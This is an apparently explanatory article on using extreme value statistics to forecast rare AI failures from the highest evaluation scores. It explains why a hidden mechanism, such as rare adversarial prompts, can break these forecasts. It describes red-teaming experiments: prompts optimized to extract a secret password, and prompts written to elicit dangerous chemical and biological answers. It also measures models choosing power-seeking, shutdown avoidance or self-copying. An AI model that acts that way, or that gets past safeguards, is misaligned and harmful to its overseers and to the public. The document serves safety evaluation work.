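# When a mixture of failure mechanisms breaks tail forecasts of AI failure rates

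## Forecasting rare AI failures from the highest test scores

Evaluators make tail forecasts to estimate how badly an AI system will fail on the worst inputs it meets after release. Because they cannot test all of those inputs beforehand, they run a smaller test and give each input a risk score, which is higher the closer the system came to failing. They then extrapolate from the highest scores to the far larger number of inputs in deployment. The method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Hydrologists apply it to floods, and insurers apply it to very large claims. The forecast can be badly wrong when a system fails in more than one way, because the highest test scores may come from one kind of failure and the worst deployment failures from another.

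### Why counting failures is not enough

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* points out that an evaluation may cover thousands of examples, while the released model handles billions of queries a day. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give an example in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, in which one in every hundred million prompts will probably get a chat model to do something it should refuse. An evaluation of a million prompts would have about a 1% chance of containing even one such prompt, while a deployment of ten billion prompts would contain about a hundred.

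An evaluator who counts failures in that evaluation will most likely find none, which is weak evidence of safety at scale. If a million randomly chosen prompts produce no failures, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about three in a million. That bound still allows 30,000 failures over ten billion prompts. The true number could be a hundred or zero, and the test result would look the same. The bound falls only in proportion to the number of tests, so the evaluator would need about thirty billion prompts without a failure to lower it to one in ten billion.

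This problem remains even when the evaluation set is a fair sample of what users will send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Anthropic's post, distinguishes it from distribution shift, where deployment inputs differ systematically from test inputs. The paper assumes that both sets come from the same distribution and differ only in size. The definitions below make the same assumption.

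A continuous score keeps information that a pass/fail count loses. A model may refuse two prompts even though one had a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer and the other had a one-in-a-trillion chance. Jones and colleagues call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They use it to ask, for example, whether any of 10,000 attempts to break a model's safeguards will succeed, given 100 attempts that all failed. Anthropic compares the approach to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict the temperature further down. The comparison also illustrates how such forecasts can fail, which Anthropic's post does not mention. Many lakes have a thermocline, a layer in which the temperature drops sharply, and readings taken only above it give a poor prediction of the temperature below.

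### Basic terms

The table uses one imaginary evaluation of 10,000 prompts, of which 100 score above 5 and 10 score above 7. Logarithms are natural.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation set, of size M | The inputs scored before release | M = 10,000 prompts |
| Deployment set, of size N | The inputs the system meets afterwards | N = 10 billion prompts |
| Survival function, S(x) | The share of inputs whose risk score exceeds x | S(5) is about 100/10,000 = 0.01 |
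| One-in-n score, Q(n) | The score that one input in n exceeds, so that S(Q(n)) = 1/n | Q(100) is about 5 and Q(1,000) about 7 |
| Depth | Minus the logarithm of the survival; Q(n) lies at depth log n | The score 5 lies at depth log 100 = 4.6 |
| Threshold, u | The level above which the evaluator studies the scores | u = 5 leaves 100 scores |
| Excess | The amount by which a score exceeds the threshold | A score of 6.2 has an excess of 1.2 |
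| Top k scores | The k highest evaluation scores | For k = 10, the ten scores above 7 |

Depth is a convenient scale because each tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3 to it. The highest of the 10,000 scores lies at a depth of roughly 9.2, and the one-in-ten-billion score at 23.0. An evaluator who works from the top ten scores therefore has data over a depth range of about 2.3, from 6.9 to 9.2, and extrapolates over another 13.8. In the example, the one-in-n score rises by 2 points from n = 100 to n = 1,000. If it keeps rising by 2 points for every further factor of ten, the one-in-ten-billion score will be 21.

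The forecast uses only the highest scores and leaves out the other 9,990 because a distribution can fit typical values very well and still misjudge the extremes. *Forecasting extreme outcomes*, an introduction to the subject on an online forum, gives the example of human height. Heights follow a normal distribution out to two or three standard deviations from the mean, but a forecaster who extends the normal curve beyond that will underestimate the height of the tallest people.

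### Risk across inputs and risk across repeated outputs

The tail in these definitions runs across different inputs. A single prompt can also have a tail of rare outputs, because a model usually chooses its words partly at random and can answer differently each time. If a prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, it will almost certainly look safe when sampled once, but ten million samples would produce about ten harmful answers. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding such rare outputs. The method samples from the model itself and periodically moves the sampling budget towards partial responses that look more likely to end in the rare event.

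An evaluator may need to handle both tails in sequence. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) first estimates each query's probability of producing a harmful output, which serves as its risk score. It then uses extreme value theory to forecast how high that probability will be for the worst query not yet seen, which is a tail forecast in the sense used here. Its experiment used 7,725 queries (309 originals with 25 paraphrases each), with 30% as the evaluation set and the rest representing deployment.

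Jones and colleagues keep the two apart by defining separate quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n inputs. The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one bad output when the model answers each of the n inputs once:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the elicitation probability of input i. Take a million prompts, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. The worst-query risk is only one in a million, but the aggregate risk is 63%. So a low forecast for the worst input does not mean that harmful outputs will be rare overall, and Jones and colleagues observed high aggregate risk in their own tests even where no single query had a high elicitation probability.

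### The limit theorem for excesses

A theorem from the 1970s about values above a high threshold gives reason to think that tails can usually take only certain shapes. Without that restriction, extrapolating from the highest scores would be guesswork.

De Haan (1971), in *Weak Limits of Residual Life Times*, used the example of a light bulb that has burned for t hours and asked how much longer it will last. The bulb's remaining life is the excess of its lifetime over the threshold t. If lifetimes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1,000 hours, a bulb that has burned for 5,000 hours will last another 1,000 on average, and its remaining life has the same distribution as a new bulb's. Only the exponential distribution has this property. For other lifetime distributions, the distribution of the remaining life changes with t, and de Haan asked what form it approaches as t grows.

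Balkema and de Haan took this further in *Residual Life Time at Great Age* (1974), as did Pickands in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics* (1975). Their theorem concerns the excesses over a threshold, rescaled by a suitable constant at each threshold. If the distribution of the rescaled excesses approaches a continuous limit as the threshold rises towards the top of the original distribution, that limit is a generalized Pareto distribution. Such a limit exists exactly when the maxima of larger and larger samples, suitably shifted and rescaled, also have a limiting distribution. Smith and Weissman, in their draft textbook *Extreme Values*, credit Pickands with the general equivalence and Balkema and de Haan with the same result for tails that are not of the bounded type.

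The generalized Pareto distribution has a scale σ, which stretches it, and a shape parameter ξ (xi), which determines how quickly the tail thins out. For a high threshold u, the share of excesses larger than y is approximately

$$\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

or $e^{-y/\sigma}$ when ξ is zero. Evaluators who fit this distribution to excesses call the method peaks over threshold. The sign of ξ divides tails into three classes, which take their names from the corresponding limits for maxima. The last column shows how much the class matters even at a moderate distance above the threshold.

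| Class | Shape ξ | Kind of tail | Examples | Share of excesses above 4σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet | Positive | Power law, with no upper limit | Pareto and t distributions | 11% at ξ = 0.5 |
| Gumbel | Zero | Excesses approach an exponential distribution | Exponential, normal, lognormal | 1.8% |
| Weibull | Negative | Bounded: scores have a highest possible value | Beta distribution | 0.03% at ξ = −0.2 |

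For power-law tails, many authors report the tail index α = 1/ξ instead of ξ, so that a smaller α means a heavier tail.

Pickands notes that the theorem's condition holds for all common continuous distributions. Smith and Weissman give two kinds of exception. A distribution with survival 1/log x has a tail so heavy that the one-in-n score grows like $e^n$, and discrete distributions such as the Poisson are too lumpy to have a smooth limit. Discrete scores are the more likely problem in AI evaluation. A grader that awards whole marks from 1 to 10 produces many tied scores at the top, and the theorem doesn't justify extrapolating from them.

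### How high a threshold must be

The theorem guarantees a limit as the threshold keeps rising, but the approximation may still be poor at the threshold an evaluator has chosen, and the sample limits how high that threshold can go. *Extremes and regular variation (2020)* notes that a very high threshold leaves too few excesses to work with, while a low one brings in scores that reflect the middle of the distribution instead of its tail.

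Convergence to the limit can be very slow, even for the normal distribution. Smith and Weissman show that, for the maximum of n normal draws, the error of the Gumbel approximation shrinks only in proportion to 1/log n. Going from ten thousand draws to ten billion therefore cuts the error by a factor of about 2.5. They also show that at any finite n, a distribution with a slightly negative shape fits better than the Gumbel limit. For n = 10,000, their formula gives a shape of about −0.07. A negative shape implies a highest possible value, although the normal distribution has none. A negative shape ξ estimated from a few thousand scores therefore does not show that the system's risk has a ceiling.

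Simulations show the same difficulty at sample sizes that AI evaluators often use. *Asymptotic tail properties of Poisson mixture distributions* (2023) reports tests of the generalized Pareto fit on simulated samples of 1,000 counts each, with the threshold at the 95th or the 97.5th percentile. Theory guarantees a generalized Pareto limit for two of the distributions. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, which leaves at most 50 excesses, the test still rejected the fit in a high proportion of their samples because the threshold was too low for the limit to show.

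### A mixture of mechanisms

All these examples concern a single distribution that approaches its limit gradually. AI systems can present a harder case. Suppose that most users of a chat model send ordinary requests, and a small share e of prompts are adversarial, written to defeat the model's safeguards. The two groups have different score distributions. Let F(x) be the share of all prompts that score x or less, so that F(x) = 1 − S(x), and let $F_0$ and $F_1$ be the corresponding shares among ordinary and adversarial prompts. Then

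$$F=(1-e)F_0+eF_1.$$

Statisticians call $F$ a mixture and $F_0$ and $F_1$ its components. For AI failures, each component corresponds to a mechanism, which is one way that failures arise.

In the earlier example, suppose that one prompt in a million is adversarial and that half of the adversarial prompts score above 20. An evaluation set of 10,000 prompts then has a 99% chance of containing no adversarial prompts. In that case, the evaluator sees only ordinary prompts, extrapolates from them that scores become ten times rarer with every 2 points, and predicts about three scores above 20 among the ten billion deployment prompts. But the deployment set will contain about 10,000 adversarial prompts, and about 5,000 of them will score above 20. A hidden mechanism is one that, like this one, is too rare to appear in the evaluation set but common enough to appear in deployment.

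Schwarzer and Niekum built a small version of this situation. They gave a language model a secret password, told it never to reveal the password, and scored prompts by how likely the model was to reveal it. Most of the prompts came from four families of moderately effective templates. The remaining 0.32% ended in text that an optimization algorithm had tuned against that model. An evaluation set of 44 prompts contains 0.14 of these tuned prompts on average, and a deployment set of 891 contains about three. The researchers chose the 0.32% themselves, so it is not an estimate of how often real users attack a model. They expect mixtures in practice because real prompts span many topics and harmful prompts tend to cluster into kinds of attack.

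The limit theorem still holds for such a mixture, because $F$ is itself a single distribution and, above a high enough threshold, one component normally supplies almost all of the scores and determines the shape of the tail. But every threshold available in the evaluation set may be below that level. The forecast can then fail, because the evaluator fits the tail of $F_0$ and extends it into a region where most of the scores come from $F_1$.

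## Choosing a risk score and fitting its tail

For a language model, the risk score is usually computed from the elicitation probability p, the chance that a single answer to the input shows the unwanted behavior. Evaluators measure or approximate p, transform it to a scale with no upper limit, and fit a tail to the highest values. How they do each step affects the forecast.

### Measuring the elicitation probability

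The most direct way to measure p is to sample many answers to the same prompt and count the bad ones, but this takes a lot of samples when p is small. In one experiment in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. When the model gave one answer to each, choosing the most likely next word at every step, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer, compared with 74% that got at least one when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each. An evaluator who sampled only a few answers per prompt would score most of these prompts zero, and it isn't possible to fit a tail to tied zeros.

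Importance sampling lowers the cost. The researchers altered the model's internal activations so that it complied more often, sampled s answers from the altered model, and gave each harmful answer a weight to correct for the alteration:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\frac{P_0(x_i)}{P_1(x_i)}\,h_i.$$

Here $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the probabilities of answer $x_i$ under the original and the altered model, and $h_i$ is 1 if a judge model rates the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's weights.

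Jones and colleagues mostly used a substitute that takes less compute, the probability that the model answers with one fixed sentence containing the harmful information. A single pass through the model gives this probability without sampling, but the probability leaves out every other wording of the same information. They also used the probability of one key word in that sentence, given the words before it. This is usually much higher, but it matches a real attack only if the attacker can write the beginning of the model's reply. Either way, the forecast covers only that sentence or word, not harmful answers in general.

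### Removing the ceiling

Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so they make poor scores for extrapolation. If the one-in-100 prompt has p = 0.5 and the one-in-1,000 prompt has p = 0.9, a straight line puts the one-in-10,000 prompt at 1.3. High probabilities also bunch together just below 1. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) found that this bunching distorted the estimated shape of a toxicity score's tail, and that the fit became acceptable after a logit transform. Very small probabilities are also hard to tell apart, because one in a million and one in a trillion are both close to zero.

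Two common transforms spread probabilities over the whole number line. The logit is log(p/(1 − p)). Jones and colleagues instead used

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p),$$

which they call the elicitation score. Both preserve the order of the inputs, so the ten riskiest prompts stay the same and only the spacing between them changes.

| p | Logit | ψ |
|---|---|---|
| One in a trillion | −27.6 | −3.3 |
| One in a million | −13.8 | −2.6 |
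| One in a thousand | −6.9 | −1.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

The two scales nearly agree when p is close to 1 but differ when p is small, as it is for most prompts that an evaluator scores before release. Suppose the one-in-100 prompt has a p of one in a million and the one-in-1,000 prompt a p of one in a thousand. On the logit scale, a straight line through these points rises by 6.9 for each further factor of ten in rarity, which gives p = 0.5 for the one-in-10,000 prompt and 0.999 for the one-in-100,000 prompt. On the ψ scale, a straight line halves −log p each time, which gives 0.03 and 0.18 for the same two prompts. The two forecasts would probably lead to different release decisions.

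Ocean engineers have the same problem with waves. They can study wave height or the drag force on a platform, which is proportional to the square of the height. Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan (2010), in *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling*, fitted one model to North Sea wave heights and another to the squares of those heights. The heights gave a 100-year wave of 14.66 meters and a shape parameter of −0.12, which implies a highest possible wave. The squared heights gave a 100-year wave of 16.27 meters, after conversion back to meters, and a shape parameter of 0.11, which implies no limit. The gap between the two estimates grows as the forecast reaches further out.

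Their remedy is to estimate the scale along with the tail. They raise the data to a power λ and fit λ with the other parameters, so uncertainty about λ widens the forecast. A good choice of λ can also bring the data closer to the limiting form. For the normal distribution, squaring the values reduces the approximation error from order 1/log n to order 1/(log n)². An evaluator with ten high scores has too little data to estimate another parameter well, but can at least make the forecast on both the logit and ψ scales and report the difference.

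The argument for ψ in particular is loose. Jones and colleagues start from scaling laws for training, in which the logarithm of a model's average loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of computing power. They suggest that drawing more queries and keeping the riskiest resembles a search that improves with effort, so ψ might rise linearly with log n. They present this as intuition. Their plots of high scores provide better support, since many of them are close to straight.

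### The tail line

The tail line is a straight line through the logarithm of the survival function, fitted to the top k scores. Jones and colleagues, who call it the Gumbel-tail method, use k = 10. The evaluator sorts the M scores and estimates the share of inputs above the i-th highest as i/(M + 1). Schwarzer and Niekum inferred this rule from a plot in the original paper, whose text does not give one. Ordinary least squares then finds the a and b for which

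$$\log S(x)\approx ax+b$$

fits the top k points best. The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer. The one-in-n score has log S = −log n, and solving for it gives the forecast:

$$Q(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}.$$

The formula printed in Jones and colleagues' paper has log n − b, which does not follow from the equation above it. An evaluator who copies it will get the wrong forecast unless b is zero. The choice of outcome variable also matters because, as Schwarzer and Niekum point out, regressing the scores on log S gives a different line from regressing log S on the scores.

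If the scores are values of ψ, the formula p = exp(−e^(−ψ)) converts the forecast back to a probability. A straight line in ψ means that −log p shrinks as a power of n, the power law that Jones and colleagues report.

The method assumes that log S, the log of the survival function, stays linear out to deployment depth. Log S does not always become linear when the maxima of large samples approach a Gumbel distribution, although Jones and colleagues argue that it does. Maxima of normal samples approach a Gumbel distribution, but the normal distribution's log S keeps bending downward no matter how far into the tail it is measured.

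### Peaks over threshold

Peaks over threshold allows the tail to bend, because the generalized Pareto distribution has a shape ξ as well as a scale σ. Evaluators usually fit it to the k excesses $y_i$ above the threshold u by maximum likelihood, which chooses the σ and ξ that make the observed excesses most probable. For ξ other than zero, this means maximizing

$$-k\log\sigma-\left(1+\frac{1}{\xi}\right)\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\left(1+\frac{\xi y_i}{\sigma}\right).$$

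No formula gives the answer directly, so software searches for it numerically. With z for the share of all scores above u, the forecast is

$$Q(n)=u+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left((nz)^{\xi}-1\right),$$

or u + σ log(nz) when ξ is zero. The product nz is the number of inputs expected above the threshold among n. Notation varies between authors. Charpentier and Flachaire (2019), in *Pareto models for risk management*, use the tail index α = 1/ξ and a scale equal to σ/ξ, so an evaluator who puts σ from one source into a formula from the other will get a wrong answer.

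### The Hill estimator and Weissman's formula

Insurers and financial risk managers often assume a power-law tail from the start, which leaves only the shape to estimate. The Hill estimator does this by averaging the logarithms of the top k scores, measured from the next score down. With scores sorted from the highest, $x_1$, downward,

$$\hat\xi=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{x_i}{x_{k+1}}.$$

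Weissman's formula extends the power law from that (k + 1)-th score:

$$Q(n)=x_{k+1}\left(\frac{nk}{M}\right)^{\hat\xi}.$$

The calculation is quick to do by hand, but the result depends heavily on k. A small k makes the estimate noisy, while a large k biases it by including scores from outside the tail (Németh and Zempléni, 2018, *Regression estimator for the tail index*).

The estimator also requires positive scores, and ψ is negative whenever p is below 37%. An evaluator can instead apply it to $e^{\psi}$, which equals 1/(−log p) and is always positive. The estimate is then the average excess of ψ over the threshold, and Weissman's formula becomes the forecast for an exponential tail in ψ. On that scale, the Hill estimator and the tail line assume the same tail and differ only in how they fit it.

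### The three fits on one sample

Suppose that an evaluator scores 1,000 prompts, and that the true one-in-n score rises by exactly 2 points for each factor of ten, from 5 at one in 100 to 7 at one in 1,000. The true tail is then exponential, with a one-in-100,000 score of 11 and a one-in-ten-million score of 15. The ten highest scores in this invented sample lie close to where they would fall on average:

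7.50, 6.63, 6.20, 5.91, 5.69, 5.52, 5.37, 5.25, 5.14, 5.05

The eleventh, 4.96, is the threshold. Suppose also that the system fails on any input that scores above 15. The last column then gives the predicted number of failures in a deployment of ten billion inputs.

| Fit | Estimates | Q(100,000) | Q(10 million) | Failures in ten billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True tail | | 11.0 | 15.0 | 1,000 |
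| Tail line | a = −0.95, b = 0.14 | 12.3 | 17.1 | 7,300 |
| Peaks over threshold | σ = 1.13, ξ = −0.29 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 0 |
| Peaks over threshold, ξ fixed at 0 | σ = 0.87 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 920 |
| Hill and Weissman | ξ = 0.15 | 14.3 | 29.1 | 74,000 |

The forecasts range from no failures to 74,000, even though the sample has no unusual scores and only one mechanism. The tail line assumes the right kind of tail but still predicts seven times too many failures, partly because its plotting positions tend to raise forecasts.

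Peaks over threshold underestimates the risk the most. It estimates a negative shape, which implies that no input can score above about 8.9. The data barely support this ceiling, because the fitted distribution makes the ten excesses only 1.3 times as probable as an exponential distribution does. Fixing the shape at zero brings the forecast close to the truth because the tail here is exponential. With a heavier tail, the same restriction would make the forecasts too low.

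The Hill estimator makes the opposite mistake: its estimate of ξ is always positive, so it fits a power law whether or not one exists. The estimate also depends on where the score's zero lies. If the evaluator adds 10 to every score and subtracts 10 from the resulting forecast, the one-in-100,000 forecast falls from 14.3 to 11.9, while the other fits do not change. Most AI risk scores, unlike losses in dollars, have no natural zero. This is a good reason to avoid the Hill estimator unless the evaluator has first chosen a scale on which a power law is plausible.

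### How the tail line performed on language models

Jones and colleagues ran the main test of the tail line on language models. They used 19 questions about dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote prompts that might draw out the answers. For each question, they gave it a fixed set of instructions, independently sampled 100,000 prompts, and removed any that already contained the key word of the answer. They then scored the prompts on four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, and the base model of each, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

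To imitate a release, they randomly split each pool of prompts into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They used the top ten evaluation scores to forecast the highest elicitation probability in each deployment set, then compared the forecast with the true value. Their baseline, a log-normal model, fits a normal distribution to all the evaluation values of ψ and calculates the expected maximum from it. Comparing the two methods tests whether the highest scores predict the extremes better than the whole sample does.

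Jones and colleagues measured error as the difference between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and the true probability, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 for the tail line and 2.4 for the baseline. The tail line came within a factor of ten of the true probability in 72% of cases. It was too low in 34% of cases, while the baseline was too low in 72%. This difference matters because an underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

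An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average, because the accurate ones contribute at most 0.72 to the 1.7. In that case, the tail line was usually good but sometimes very bad, and an evaluator with a single evaluation set would not know which kind of forecast she had.

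Increasing the evaluation set from 100 prompts to 1,000 reduced the tail line's average error by 0.68 and the baseline's by only 0.08. For forecasts to 10,000 deployment prompts, the tail line's error with 100 evaluation prompts was 2.15, close to the baseline's 2.10. In a sample that small, the top ten scores are the top tenth, and many of them may not belong to the tail. With 1,000 evaluation prompts, the tail line's error at the same deployment size was 1.29 and the baseline's was 2.03. The paper reports that 86% of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 came within a factor of ten.

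The paper also covers other quantities and a different kind of behavior, making misaligned choices. The researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model for its product, and measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was under each one to pick the misaligned option in multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

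| Quantity forecast | Error measure | Tail line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a harmful sentence | Log error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts on which the key word's probability passes a set level | Log error | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful sentence in deployment | Log error | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice, single questions | Absolute error | 0.05 | 0.12 |
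| The same, summarized over sets of ten questions | Absolute error | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | Log error | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The tail line's advantage is largest for shares of prompts. A moderate error in the forecast score can cause a very large error in how many prompts pass a given level, as the failures column of the invented example shows. On sets of ten questions, the advantage disappears. The low absolute errors for misaligned choices make the method look slightly better than it is, because many evaluation sets already contained a system prompt under which the model preferred the misaligned option. On single questions where the evaluation set contained no such prompt, and a forecast was therefore needed, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18.

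Since most of these scores came from fixed sentences, the researchers also ran a smaller test with sampled answers. For each setting, they sampled 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts, or 500 where harmful answers were very rare, and counted the answers that contained the key word. The average log error was 0.17. When some deployment prompt had a p above 0.5 but no evaluation prompt did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

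They also used the forecasts to decide whether a team searching for a model's worst failures should generate many prompts with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. Choosing by forecast gave the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. The forecasts were right 79% of the time when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

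Jones and colleagues acknowledge that using ten scores makes the forecast sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the evaluation set, and that this set may be too small to reach the true tail. Their largest deployment set was less than a thousand times the size of their smallest evaluation set, because checking a forecast for billions of prompts would mean scoring them all. They also note that attackers may change their prompts in response to the model. They suggest that future forecasts should test the fit of the tail and include uncertainty estimates, which theirs did not.

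### What the test leaves open about mixtures

In the misuse experiments, the evaluation and deployment prompts came from the same generator, which was one model following one set of instructions for each question. A smaller test added a second set of instructions. This design removes distribution shift, but it probably also makes the prompts more alike than those of real users. Some real users write in other languages, paste in long documents or use attack software, and each group may cause failures through a different mechanism.

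The generator could still have produced some rare kinds of prompt. If one prompt in 10,000 was of an especially effective kind, an evaluation set of 1,000 would have had about a 10% chance of containing one, and a deployment set of 90,000 would have contained about nine. Some of the very large errors may have arisen this way. The paper does not sort prompts into kinds or examine the worst misses separately, so we can't tell from its averages whether those errors came from a hidden mechanism or from ordinary noise in ten scores. A mechanism that affects one prompt in ten million would probably not have appeared among the 1.9 million prompts that the researchers generated for the 19 questions, but it would affect about a thousand prompts in a deployment of ten billion.

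The system prompts are closer to a deliberate mixture. The researchers built them from 21 subject areas, 15 tones, three levels of detail and three ways of using examples, which makes 2,835 combinations with about 35 prompts each. An evaluation set of 1,000 has only a 30% chance of containing any given combination, while a deployment set of 90,000 contains nearly all of them. Forecasts on single questions were still accurate. But the evaluation set almost certainly includes every subject area and every tone, so the combinations it misses combine features that it does include. The accurate forecasts are therefore weak evidence about a failure mechanism that has nothing in common with the inputs an evaluator has scored.

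## The error to expect from the top k scores when there is one mechanism

An evaluator has to know how wrong a forecast can be when every failure comes from one mechanism to tell the effect of a hidden mechanism from ordinary noise in ten scores. Schwarzer and Niekum work this out for the tail line by splitting its error into a rank error, which arises because the top scores fall at random positions in the tail, and a curvature error, which arises when the tail isn't straight. A hidden mechanism adds a third error, the occupancy error.

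### Splitting the error

Let q(y) be the score at depth y, so that Q(n) = q(log n). The slope q′(y) is the rise in score per unit of depth, and one unit of depth is a factor of 2.7 in rarity. In the earlier example, where the score rises by 2 points for each factor of ten, the slope is 2/2.3 = 0.87. The forecast error is the tail line's score at depth log N minus the highest score in the deployment set.

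For any continuous score, the survival of a randomly chosen input is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, because 1% of inputs lie in the top 1%, 2% in the top 2%, and so on. Its depth therefore has an exponential distribution with mean 1. So the depths of the top k scores vary between evaluation sets in the same way for every model, and models differ only in q, which turns depths into scores.

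The highest evaluation score lies at a depth of about log M. Near that depth, q is approximately a straight line plus a bend:

$$q(\log M+t)\approx q(\log M)+q'(\log M)\,t+\tfrac12\,q''(\log M)\,t^2.$$

Adding a constant to every score adds the same constant to the tail line's forecast, and doubling every score doubles the forecast. The constant q(log M) therefore cancels out of the error, and the straight part contributes q′(log M) times a random number Z. The distribution of Z depends on k, on the ratio N/M and on where the evaluator places the top scores, but not on the model. The bend contributes the curvature error C:

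$$\text{forecast}-\text{highest deployment score}=q'(\log M)\,Z+C+\text{remainder}.$$

### Why the rank error tends to be positive

The tail line places the i-th highest score at a survival of i/(M + 1), known as the Weibull plotting position. This is the correct average survival, but the line uses the logarithm of survival, and taking the logarithm of an average gives a different answer from averaging the logarithms. If the top score's survival is 0.0005 in one evaluation set and 0.0015 in another, the average survival is 0.001, which has a depth of 6.91. But the two depths are 7.60 and 6.50, which average 7.05.

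The exact average depth of the i-th highest of M scores is

$$d_i=\frac1i+\frac1{i+1}+\dots+\frac1M.$$

For large M, the Weibull position is too shallow by about 0.58 for the top score and by about 1/(2i) for the i-th highest score after that. The evaluator therefore treats the top scores as more common than they usually are and places them too close together in depth. This makes the line too high and makes the score rise too quickly with depth. Regressing log survival on the scores, instead of the scores on log survival, makes the rise faster still. With k = 10, the forecast rises 32% too fast on average. The positions account for 21 percentage points of this error and the direction of the regression for the other 11.

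The average error therefore grows as the forecast extends further out. The table gives this error for k = 10 and a large evaluation set, in units of q′(log M). Schwarzer and Niekum checked these values by applying the tail line to a million simulated samples from an exponential distribution, and the averages agreed to within about 0.005. The last column gives the deployment size at which the expected highest score would match the average forecast if the tail were exactly exponential.

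| N/M | Average error against the highest deployment score | Average error against Q(N) | Deployment size that the forecast fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 1.3 N |
| 5 | 0.57 | 1.15 | 1.8 N |
| 10 | 0.79 | 1.37 | 2.2 N |
| 100 | 1.53 | 2.10 | 4.6 N |
| 1,000 | 2.26 | 2.83 | 9.6 N |

The errors against Q(N) are larger by 0.58 because the highest of N scores lies, on average, that much deeper than log N.

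Suppose a model's −log p halves for every factor of ten in rarity, as in the earlier example on the ψ scale. The slope q′ is then log 2/log 10 = 0.30, and at N/M = 100 the average forecast of ψ is 1.53 × 0.30 = 0.46 too high. If the riskiest deployment prompt's true chance of producing a harmful answer is one in a thousand, −log p is 6.9. Raising ψ by 0.46 multiplies −log p by 0.63, which gives 4.4, so the bias alone raises the forecast probability to 1.3%, or about one in 80.

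Schwarzer and Niekum argue against relying on this bias as a safety margin, because its size depends on k, on N/M and on the slope of the tail. The bias can also change sign. With about 80 or more top scores and a deployment ten times the size of the evaluation set, the average rank error is slightly negative. An evaluator who wants a margin can choose one openly and add it to an unbiased forecast.

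### Better plotting positions, and the noise that remains

Statisticians have proposed many plotting positions. *Diagnostic Tools for Extreme Value Regression Models* (Mackay, Richards and Jonathan, 2026) notes that practitioners differ on which to use and that the best choice depends on the kind of plot. The table compares the depths that three common rules assign with the true average depths, for an evaluation set of 1,000.

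| Rule | Survival of the i-th highest score | Top score | Second | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | i/(M + 1) | 6.91 | 6.22 | 4.61 |
| Hazen | (i − 0.5)/M | 7.60 | 6.50 | 4.66 |
| Gringorten | (i − 0.44)/(M + 0.12) | 7.49 | 6.46 | 4.65 |
| True average depth | | 7.49 | 6.49 | 4.66 |

Gringorten's rule comes close to the true averages at every rank. With it, the average rank error ranges from −0.42 to 0.20 over 49 combinations of k (from 5 to 50) and N/M (from 2 to 1,000), compared with −0.07 to 3.11 with the Weibull rule.

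An evaluator can also remove the average error exactly. The simplest way is to regress the scores on their average depths $d_i$, then read the line at log n to forecast the one-in-n score, or at about log N + 0.58 to forecast the expected highest of N scores. On a straight tail, this works for every k. It also explains why the tail line predicted too many failures from the invented sample of ten scores. Those scores lie almost exactly at their average values, so plotting them at their average depths puts them on a straight line and gives a forecast very close to the true 1,000 failures.

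If the evaluator keeps the original regression of log survival on the scores, the correction depends on k. For k = 10, she must multiply each average depth's distance from their mean by 1.087. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that no fixed set of positions removes this regression's bias at every k for two different deployment sizes.

These corrections fix only the average error. The depths of the top scores still vary at random, and the evaluator cannot observe them. Schwarzer and Niekum calculate the error for k = 10, M = 44 and N = 891, the sizes in their password experiment. With Weibull positions, the mean square of Z is 10.4, and the squared bias accounts for only 1.0 of this. Correcting the positions lowers the mean square to 7.1, partly because the corrected line amplifies random errors less. No forecast that uses only the top ten scores, and that shifts and scales with them, can have a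 mean square below 5.1. Of that minimum, 1.6 comes from the deployment set, since the depth of its highest score is random too.

A simpler forecast has a mean squared error of 5.5, which is close to the minimum. It takes the tenth-highest score and adds the average excess of the nine scores above it, multiplied by the depth still to cover. Its errors average zero on an exponential tail. The method is nearly the same as peaks over threshold with the shape fixed at zero.

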